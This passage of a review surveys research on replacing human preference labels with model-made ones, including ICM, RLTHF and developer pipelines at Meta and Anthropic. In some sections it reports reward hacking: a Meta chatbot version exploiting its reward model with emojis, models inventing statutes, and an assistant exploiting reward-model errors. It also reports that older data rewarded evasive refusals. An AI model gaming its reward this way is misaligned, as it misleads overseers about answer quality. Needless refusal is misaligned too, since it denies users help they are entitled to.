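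In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned which pairs to send to people for labeling. They built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They could then make many mixed datasets, using the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest, and train a reward model on each.

The researchers then fit a regression that predicts a reward model's RewardBench score from traits of the pairs sent to people, such as how many have long prompts or two similar answers. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The regression let them compare many mixtures without training on each and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

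Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures of human and model labels scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), a blog post about the project, also reports that a mixture with about 37% human labels outperformed the fully human version of MultiPref.

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple examples may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models. A crowdworker may not know whether a difficult proof or a piece of legal advice is correct, so giving people the prompts a model finds hardest may not always help.

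The headline gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the mixtures to do well on RewardBench. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the advantage was 2–3%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also warns that most preference benchmarks have synthetic or automatically generated labels, which could favor model-made training labels. A better reward model also doesn't guarantee an equally large improvement in a language model trained with it.

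### Finding suspicious labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for likely mistakes in a different way, by checking which labels conflict with the rest:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one.
4. They sort the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data, while a small or negative one suggests a mistake.
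5. People label pairs from the suspicious end. The program reverses the most extreme labels automatically.
6. The researchers train a new reward model on the corrected labels and those that look trustworthy, then repeat the process.

Xu and colleagues report that model-made labels, corrected through human checks and automatic reversals, matched the quality of full human labeling on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and the Reddit summaries with 6–7% of the human effort. If a model mislabels 20% of pairs, people who check 7% of the pairs can directly fix at most about a third of the errors. The rest of the improvement has to come from the automatic reversals and from applying what the reward model learns to other pairs.

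The researchers counted the original human labels as correct, so the accuracy test necessarily favored people. Yet language models trained on the cleaned-up labels did better than models trained on all the human ones, possibly because the procedure also reduced noise in the original human labels.

This method works best when the labeler's mistakes are scattered. If the labeler consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn that preference, and the biased labels will look trustworthy. A correct label favoring a short answer could then look like a mistake, and the program might reverse it. The researchers have people check a sample of the labels that look most trustworthy, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or under 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000, so the check might catch only a gross bias.

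### Measuring the labeler's bias

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use human labels to measure a consistent bias in AI labels and subtract it. Mixing a few human labels in with the AI labels does little to remove such a bias.

Suppose the company that wants plain paragraphs has a model label 10,000 pairs, and the model picks the answer with bullet points in 80% of them, while people would pick it in only 40%. Adding 500 human labels lowers the overall share only to 78%. But if the model also labels those 500 pairs, the company can compare the two sets of labels and see that the model picks bullet points about 40 percentage points too often. Subtracting this from the model's 80% gives about 40%, with a sampling error of two or three points.

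Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the DPO loss. Let $L_N$ be the average loss on the many pairs with only model labels and $L_n$ the average loss on the few pairs that people have also labeled. With $\hat Z$ for the model's labels and $Z$ for the human ones, the corrected loss is

$$L = L_N(\hat Z) - \big[L_n(\hat Z) - L_n(Z)\big].$$

The bracketed term estimates how much using model labels instead of human labels changes the loss. If the model and the people agree on every pair, this term is zero and the human labels don't change the loss.

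The correction works best when people label answers written by the developer's own model. If another model wrote the answers, each pair needs a weight that reflects how much more or less likely the developer's model would be to write it. These weights can become extreme. If the developer's model gives each token of a 100-token answer 1.1 times the probability that the other model does, the weight for that answer alone is almost 14,000. Collecting new labels on the developer's model's own answers avoids this problem, though the method does not strictly require it.

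Having people label only suspicious pairs targets the model's mistakes, but it also makes the model look worse than it is, so the company will subtract too much when correcting for bias. To measure the bias accurately, the company needs either some randomly chosen pairs or a record of how likely each pair was to be chosen.

In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, Xia and colleagues found that their corrected methods did better than simply mixing the labels, and nearly as well as training on data in which every label was clean. A model instead of people produced some of those clean labels, so not all of the tests involved human judgement.

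### Spending a limited label budget

People also disagree with each other, so a developer with a limited budget has to decide whose preferences to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Given a description of a person, the model predicted which of two answers that person would prefer. The researchers then replaced 20% of its predictions with the true labels and trained the model on the combined set with DPO. The people were fictional and their preferences came from a synthetic dataset, so the study only simulated human labeling.

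To choose which labels to buy, they compared the small model's predictions with those of three other models. If the small model gives the first answer a probability $p$ of being preferred, and the other models give it $q$ on average, the expected squared error of the small model's prediction is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2.$$

Suppose the small model gives the first answer a 90% chance of being preferred, but the other models give it 30%. The expected error is 0.57, compared with 0.25 if all the models say 50%. The method therefore requests human labels for pairs where the small model is confident and the others disagree before pairs where all the models are unsure. Confident mistakes are the main concern behind the argument for human labels, and other models can help find them before a person looks at any pairs.

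With 20% true labels, this method achieved 75–86% of the improvement from using true labels throughout. Choosing the pairs on which the small model was least certain achieved 40–49%. The best of the other methods tested in training achieved 50–59%.

These percentages are shares of a small gap. The new method beat the next best by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale for how well the trained model predicts preferences, so the whole difference between training on the model's own predictions and training on true labels must have been a few points at most. The main comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, training the small model directly on the other models' predictions.

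Thirteen people ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited the fictional users, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Across 96 cases, the model with 20% true labels had an average rank of 2.30, almost the same as the 2.31 for the model with all true labels. But the fully labeled model took first place more often, in 38% of cases compared with 27%. A model with 20% randomly chosen true labels had an average rank of 2.75.

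A developer can also give some people more weight. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the fictional people, that group received more than a third of the label budget. The accuracy of the group's training labels rose by 9 to 10 points, while accuracy across the whole population fell. Adding a rule that gives priority to whoever the labels currently represent worst recovered part of that loss. However, these choices had little effect on the trained models, whose accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points on any measure in the two populations where the researchers varied the priorities.

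### A test with photographs of computer parts

Image classification allows a cleaner comparison, because each picture has a category that a person can check. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) collected photographs of new, used and retired data-center hardware. They used Qwen3.5, a model that can read images, to sort the training pictures into 24 kinds of part, then trained a much smaller classifier on its labels. People labeled a separate test set and could answer "none" if a picture showed none of these parts.

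The researchers then trained the classifier a little further on about 7,800 of the test pictures, using either the human labels or Qwen3.5's labels for the same pictures. They divided the test set into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until they had tested every picture.

| Labels used for the extra training | Overall accuracy | Pictures of the 24 parts | Pictures marked "none" |
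|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.1% | 72.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.5's labels | 62.6% | 73.8% | 21.0% |
| Human labels | 68.9% | 75.3% | 44.8% |

Since the pictures and the training recipe were the same, the 6.2-point difference (calculated before rounding) between the last two rows comes from the labels. About five of those points came from pictures that people had marked "none". Qwen3.5 had assigned most of these to one of the 24 categories, and the classifier learned to do the same from its labels. On pictures of the 24 parts, Qwen3.5's labels also improved the classifier, and human labels were only 1.5 points better.

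The human labels helped mainly by showing where each category ended. The problem they addressed was more like a missing instruction than an ordinary mistake, and a more detailed written definition might have supplied some of the same information.

The test has several limits. The researchers used only one random seed and one split of the pictures. They also scored the classifier against labels from the same group of annotators who supplied the human training labels, which favors human labels if those annotators had labeling habits of their own. Two annotators agreed on only 74% of pictures, and they mostly disagreed over whether to answer "none".

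The annotators also saw three suggested categories for each picture, usually including Qwen3.5's choice. If the suggestions influenced them, the human labels would have moved closer to Qwen3.5's, making the measured difference too small. Qwen3.5 was also a separate, larger model, so this was teaching by another model rather than self-training.

Lobandi and colleagues also show how much the choice of test labels can affect scores. The five classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels averaged 71.0% against model-made test labels but 64.4% against human ones. The difference was close to zero with 5% of the training data and grew as they added more. Part of the apparent progress on model-made test labels came from the classifiers learning to reproduce the labeler's mistakes.

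Hu and Sharma (2026) found a larger gap in a medical task. In *TAURUS*, they trained models to outline blood vessels in CT scans, using either human labels or labels from an automated system with a language model as reviewer. They scored the models' outlines by overlap with human outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Models trained on human labels scored 0.975 and 0.804 on two datasets, while those trained on automated labels scored 0.699 and 0.522. But the automated labels came from the first and weakest version of the system. Later versions produced much better outlines, which the researchers have not yet used for training.

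## Experiments with labels drawn from the model's own consistency

A model that judges one pair of answers at a time can give inconsistent verdicts. It might prefer the cautious reply to a question about a rental deposit but the confident reply to a nearly identical question about unpaid wages. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label thousands of examples together, and searched for the set of labels that the model judged most consistent. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses no human labels and no second model. On several tasks, training on ICM's labels worked at least as well as training on human labels. This result is the most direct experimental challenge to the claim that models need human labels.

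### How the method chooses labels

ICM turns every task into claims that the model marks true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It scores a set of labels $D$ by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i, D_{-i})\;-\;I(D),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $D_{-i}$ is every other claim with its label. The sum measures mutual predictability. To compute each term, the researchers put the other labeled claims in the prompt and read off the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions under simple rules of logical consistency that people write, such as that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50.

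Suppose two users ask about a withheld deposit and about unpaid wages. For each question, one reply asks where the user lives and another states a fixed legal deadline. This gives four claims:

1. On the deposit question, asking is better.
2. On the deposit question, the deadline is better.
3. On the wages question, asking is better.
4. On the wages question, the deadline is better.

The table shows four of the 16 possible labelings, with invented probabilities.

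| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.80 | 0 | −45 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The labels in the third row favor asking on one question and the deadline on the other, so three of them predict the fourth poorly. The first two rows each follow a single rule. ICM selects the first only because its labels are easier for this model to predict. With a model that leaned the other way, ICM would select the labels that favor the deadline, which are equally consistent.

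The last row has the best score even though it contradicts itself. Models tend to continue a pattern in the prompt, so a run of identical labels is easy to predict, and with $\alpha=50$ the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset this. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them by choosing the permitted combination of labels that scores best. Without the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on preference data. Majority-vote training collapsed in a similar way, with the model giving the same answer to every problem.

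Because thousands of claims have far too many possible labelings to try, ICM builds up a good one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Repair any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ declines over the search.

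With the published settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop in the score 61% of the time at the first step and about 1% of the time after 2,000 steps. It can also revisit earlier labels. When the researchers deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as its log probability under the pretrained model, and show that ICM maximizes a close variant of this quantity. ICM is therefore a kind of sharpening, applied to a whole set of labels instead of a single answer. The useful information comes from pretraining, so how well the method works depends on how well the model learned the task then.

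Their guarantee of accuracy requires some true labels. If a set of answers takes $L$ bits to describe under the model, then with probability $1-\delta$, its accuracy on $N$ examples with true labels differs from its overall accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Even for a very compressible set, with $L=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, lowering this limit to ten percentage points takes about 10,000 true labels. The bound guarantees nothing without true labels, so the case for ICM depends on experiments.

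### Results where the right labels are known

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks, with 2,000 to 2,600 training claims each. The task in GSM8K-verification is to judge whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it is to judge whether a claim is true on topics that attract popular misconceptions, and in Alpaca, which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The researchers used ICM to label the training claims, fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on those labels, and tested the models on new claims. Contrast-Consistent Search, in the table, is an older label-free method that searches the model's internal activations for a direction that separates contradictory statements.

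| Method | GSM8K-verification | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without examples | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

On the first two benchmarks, ICM matched training on "golden" labels, the benchmarks' own correct answers. On Alpaca, training on human labels reached 65.5%, 2.5 points below ICM. That difference is about 23 of the 933 test examples, so it could have been considerably smaller on another test set.

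The correct labels on Alpaca also came from people. Each test label was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one. ICM may simply have matched the majority view better than a single annotator did. The experiment did not compare ICM with training on majority votes, which would be a stricter test of human labels.

To test whether the models merely tolerate wrong labels, the researchers made label sets exactly as accurate as ICM's but with random errors. These sets worked substantially worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) repeated this control on two sets of opinion surveys and found a difference of about eight points on each. ICM's errors probably do less damage because they fit the rule that its correct labels follow. But this also makes them harder to catch with a method like Xu and colleagues', which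 looks for labels that conflict with the rest.

Wen and colleagues also chose a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators' labels were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training examples. ICM reached about 80%, the same as golden labels. This is good evidence that a model can hold knowledge its labelers lack, although we can infer little from it about tasks that people label well.

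### What simpler methods recover

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, investigated which parts of ICM matter. They kept its consistency rules but replaced its search with bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples in its prompt for the next. This simpler method closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many golden labels. Fine-tuning on its labels closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

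Even random labels closed 53–93% of the gap in prompting. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with golden labels. Most of the benefit there came from seeing the format and topic of the task, so Alpaca is a weak test of whether human labels are better than the model's own. GSM8K is more informative, since accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with golden labels.

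The TruthfulQA result has a different problem, which is that the consistency rule for this benchmark uses the true labels. It forces answers to the same question to share a label whenever their true labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The model only has to recognize one of them as wrong to label all four correctly. Without this leak, 90.9% would be impressive, because popular misconceptions should be hard for self-training. Wen and colleagues report that removing the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak does not explain the whole result.

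When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly ten points. Their label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, and some runs fell to 50–55%. They did not test ICM at this size. A few thousand labels may mostly bring out what a model already knows, while tens of thousands can teach it something new.

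They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the author task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require true labels to locate it. The same model scored about 75% on the author task without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper, which leaves much less improvement to attribute to ICM. Differences in prompt format may be part of the reason.

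### Assistants trained without human preference labels

Commercial preference data is harder than these benchmarks, and a single example can run to thousands of tokens, so a prompt can't hold many of them. Wen and colleagues therefore designed a version of ICM that fine-tunes a model on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on the labels of all but one part, relabels the part left out, and repeats. Where labels conflict, it keeps the one the model is most confident about.

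The researchers built one assistant from Anthropic's pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the company's production data, without the human labels, and used ICM to label 6,000 of them. They trained a reward model on those 6,000, used it to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on the human labels.

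After 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning with each reward model, the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. The production reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons. That model has its own biases, and its judgments may not match those of users, though if it was trained on human preferences, there is no obvious reason it would favor the assistant trained without them. Both assistants were far below commercial standard. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

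A further test used Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, with 5,000 preference pairs and 250,000 episodes. This time the two assistants performed equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code.

Whether ICM or human labels produced the better reward model depended on the model being trained and the number of human labels. With 5,000 unlabeled pairs, ICM beat training on 512 human labels for both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. When people labeled all 5,000 pairs, ICM was still slightly ahead for Haiku, but human labels were better on average for Sonnet. Much of the difference for Sonnet came from two difficult parts of RewardBench, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the human-trained Sonnet model reached 66%.

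This pattern supports the argument for human labels, since the stronger model gained more from them. It does not show that the labels had to express human preferences, because one of the two difficult parts was mathematics, where an answer key could supply the same correction. Wen and colleagues expect self-made labels to outperform human labels again once models are much better than people across a wide range of tasks, but the models in these experiments were not that capable.

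### A preference for poems that mention the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM had to fail. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and they always counted that poem as the better one. They told the labeling model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

A larger model or a longer search would not have helped. A second reader might always prefer the poem without the sun. The poems and the instruction are the same for both readers, so any method that uses only these must produce the same labels for both. If those labels match the first reader's taste on 70% of pairs, they match the second reader's on 30%, for an average accuracy of 50%. A model can exceed that average only if it already has information that one taste is more common, and even then it has learned nothing about this particular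 reader.

This is a missing instruction, like the company's preference for plain paragraphs. One sentence or one labeled pair would distinguish the two readers. Ten labels could in principle identify the right rule among 1,000 equally plausible ones, if each labeled pair eliminated half of those remaining.

People also supplied information of this kind in the successful experiments. They wrote the consistency rules, chose the tasks and, for the Haiku assistant, asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". In the post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers write that the method "does not obviate the need for human input". They propose having people write the principles, using ICM to label which replies follow them, and then having people check whether the model has interpreted the principles as intended.

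### Opinions of particular groups

Mahbub and colleagues tested how well a short description can replace labels. They gave Llama-3.1-70B the name of a country and used ICM to infer how people there would answer survey questions. A chat version of the model then used these answers as examples to predict responses to other questions. It was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States, it was right 81.9% of the time with inferred answers and 81.0% with real ones.

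The averages include countries where ICM did not help. It was not significantly better than giving the country's name alone for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. The researchers suggest that the pretraining data may represent some populations poorly. They then replaced four of the inferred answers for Nigeria with real ones, choosing the questions on which the model was least certain. Accuracy reached 70%, compared with 42% when they replaced four randomly chosen answers.

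Four answers can make such a difference only if they change many of the other labels. That is plausible for a method that makes labels agree with one another, but it also makes the result sensitive to chance, and the researchers used a single random seed. The "human" answers came from existing surveys. Still, the result is a useful example of a few well-chosen labels correcting errors the model could not fix on its own.

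### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, January 2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgements on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Fine-tuning on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and slightly better for three of the models.

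The gains on ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, varied by type of question. For Llama-3.1-8B, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant. Larger models did better on most types.

These benchmarks measure agreement with people. The ETHICS scenarios came from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes ambiguous cases. The results therefore show that pretrained models have learned many widely shared judgements and that ICM can elicit them. They don't show what ICM does when people disagree, which is when a developer's choice of whose labels to use matters most.

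Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM cut errors on a test of social bias to 4.1%, from 12.0% for the pretrained models and 9.9% for their chat versions. The test combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, and the right answer is to affirm the right for every group. Making labels agree across groups is therefore nearly the whole task. Some of the supposed errors may also be accurate descriptions. For example, a model that marks false the test's statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country could be describing the law there instead of expressing a bias.

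Finally, the researchers trained reward models on about 199,000 Norm Bank examples. The one trained without human labels was 71–75% accurate, slightly less than the one trained with them, but the assistant trained with it won 71.7% of direct comparisons. The win rate must therefore reflect something besides accuracy on these moral judgements.

### When another pattern is easier to find

ICM finds a consistent pattern, but it may not be the one the developer asked for. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which these two patterns differ. They tested several methods that read a model's internal activations, and they used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

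In one test, the model had to choose between two solutions to a math problem after reading that a professor favored one of them. The researchers picked the professor's choice at random, and most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. In another test, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from bootstrapping and almost every other method matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual correctness.

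Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with opinions on political questions that have no correct answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to their labels for the opinions as to those for the math. If a developer used such labels to train a reward model, the assistant could learn to favor political positions that nobody had chosen.

Rare cases also caused trouble. The researchers asked models to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after seeing unlabeled examples, at least 99% of which were safe. No method that learned from those examples had more than a 75% chance of ranking a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. A method that instead learned from true labels on a trivial task, choosing the larger of two numbers, reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B.

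Without any true labels, a developer would not notice these failures. Where people can judge the answers, checking a random sample of 200 labels is enough to distinguish a set that is 90% accurate from one that is 60% accurate. Checking is harder on tasks like identifying the author of a blog post. If people are right 60% of the time, the model's labels are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, people and the model will agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% if the labels are worthless. Telling these rates apart takes hundreds of checks.

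## What developers do with human and model-made labels

Developers of commercial models mix human and model-made labels, and in most of the pipelines described below the model also writes many of the answers it trains on. Developers' reports describe what each company did, but rarely what would have happened with different labels, because testing that requires training a second model that differs only in its labels. A company that keeps buying human labels presumably finds them worth the money, but cheaper labels might have worked as well.

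### New labels for each new version

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to language models and pick one of two replies at each turn. About once a week, the researchers retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, trained a new assistant to score highly on it, and gave that assistant to the crowdworkers. The researchers expected the newest assistant's replies to score near the top of the range, where the reward model had seen few examples and was least reliable.

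Crowdworkers preferred the assistants from this loop to one trained only on older comparisons. But the newer assistants were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among replies from early models, replies selected by an early reward model, and replies from the repeatedly updated assistants. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

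This is good evidence for fresh labels, but it doesn't show that people must provide them. People labeled both datasets, and no third assistant learned from a model's labels for the same new replies. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with DICE, fresh labels that a model made for its own answers worked better than old labels from a standard dataset.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar routine at Meta, on a larger scale. Annotators compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers in weekly batches, while Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before each round, Meta collected labels on the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of answers missing from its training data.

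Meta had also paid people to write answers, but it stopped after 27,540 examples. The researchers compared 180 of these with the model's own answers and found that the model's were often about as good, so they moved more of the budget from paying people to write answers to paying them to compare answers. For most of the project, the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on those. Llama 2's chat model thus learned largely from its own outputs, selected on the basis of human labels.

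Meta also tested GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness reward model. The reward model had an advantage because it had learned from earlier labels collected under the same guidelines. Current models are also much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023.

### How a reward model loses accuracy

Suppose an early model cites a statute in its answers about rental deposits only when it knows the relevant law. A reward model could then go wrong in five steps:

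1. People compare the early model's answers. Those that cite a statute tend to be better, so people usually choose them.
2. The reward model learns to give extra points for a statute. On these answers, the shortcut works.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so the language model starts citing statutes almost everywhere, including some that it has made up.
4. The shortcut stops working. If both answers cite a statute, it cannot separate them, and if only one does, the law may be invented.
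5. Further training favors whatever the reward model overrates. The scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

New labels can correct this if the labelers look up the statutes, because a reward model trained on their choices can learn to penalize invented laws. Labelers who don't check would reinforce the shortcut.

Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against one of them. The two reward models gave the assistant similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, which means the assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to that reward model. The test would miss any errors that both reward models shared.

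Accuracy can also fall for a reason that fresh labels do not remove. As a model improves, its answers may become more alike in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Suppose that the quality of the answers has standard deviation $s_q$ and the reward model's errors have standard deviation $s_e$, and that both follow independent normal distributions. The chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

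$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{s_q}{s_e}.$$

Accuracy is 75% when the answers vary as much as the errors. It falls to 65% if the answers become half as varied and the errors stay the same size.

The data from both companies fit this. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of the pairs where annotators called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. At Anthropic, a reward model trained on all three kinds of replies correctly ranked 74% of pairs from early models, 70% of pairs from the selected replies and 67% of pairs from the updated assistants.

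### Fifteen versions of a chatbot at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025 to play characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked replies, marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Their rankings supplied the main reward. Meta also used SFT on replies that its own models had written and the reward model had selected. It used language models as judges too, mainly to monitor problems such as preachiness.

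The researchers tested reward models from four dates on four batches of human labels. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators about replies in recorded conversations.

| Latest labels used in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
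| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every reward model did much worse on batches newer than its training data. Adding the new labels to the training data restored accuracy on those batches without reducing it on older ones. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, the reward models agreed with them on only 50–55% of pairs from newer batches, which is close to chance.

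These results support repeated labeling, but gradual drift doesn't fully explain them. The September reward model did no worse on December's labels than on October's, even though the chatbot had two more months to change. A sudden drop with no further decline suggests that the batches differed in other ways, such as in their mix of conversations. The same pattern would appear if the reward models had trained on some of the pairs used to test them.

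The labels did not need to be especially clean. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair, and reward models were scored on the pairs where all three agreed. A model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous pairs and 66.8% for the baseline without this training. This fits Lambert's view that errors in human labels are mostly noise.

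The reward model was also biased toward English replies to messages in Hindi. To correct this, Meta collected extra preference pairs and new training examples for the chatbot, and the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

Meta tested each release by showing the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with users of the current one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. But these tests compared whole releases, which often included other changes. Image generation alone, for example, raised the measure of how many people used the characters by 1.7%. None of the tests compared human labels with model-made ones.

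One test isolated the effect of fresh conversations. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Use per active user was 10.6% higher with the copy trained on recent prompts. Some of the benefit of repeated rounds may therefore come from new prompts rather than new labels.

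Version 12 of Meta's chatbot showed that a model can exploit a reward model trained on human labels. On user conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. On conversations from internal testers, the rate was 43.7%, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also begun to overuse emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

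The annotators also used a narrow standard, ranking replies by how engaging they were. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size.

### The labels that Constitutional AI replaced

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) used a written standard in place of human labels about which reply was more harmful, but kept human labels about which was more helpful.

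"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method that started with an assistant trained on human helpfulness labels. The researchers gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The assistant criticized each of its replies according to a written principle, then revised it. Supervised fine-tuning on the revisions produced a new model, which wrote two replies to each prompt, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and the human helpfulness labels, then used it to train the new model with reinforcement learning.

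Anthropic used about ten principles in place of tens of thousands of human labels about harm. It could change the standard by editing the principles and having the model relabel the data, which was one of its reasons for developing the method.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than about equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the standard for judging replies had changed along with the source of the labels. In the older data, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that." The crowdworkers who judged the finished assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so they judged the human-labeled assistants by a standard those assistants hadn't been trained on. A fairer comparison would have used new human labels collected under the new instructions.

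Anthropic's older instructions also asked crowdworkers to choose the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful refusals. In the later ICM experiments, Anthropic trained assistants without any human preference labels, even for helpfulness, but these were research models.

### Skywork's combination of people, tools and models

Few open projects can afford new human labels every week. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead trained a preference model on public datasets and used it in place of human labelers while training their language model. The quality of such a preference model depends on the public labels, many of which came from models.

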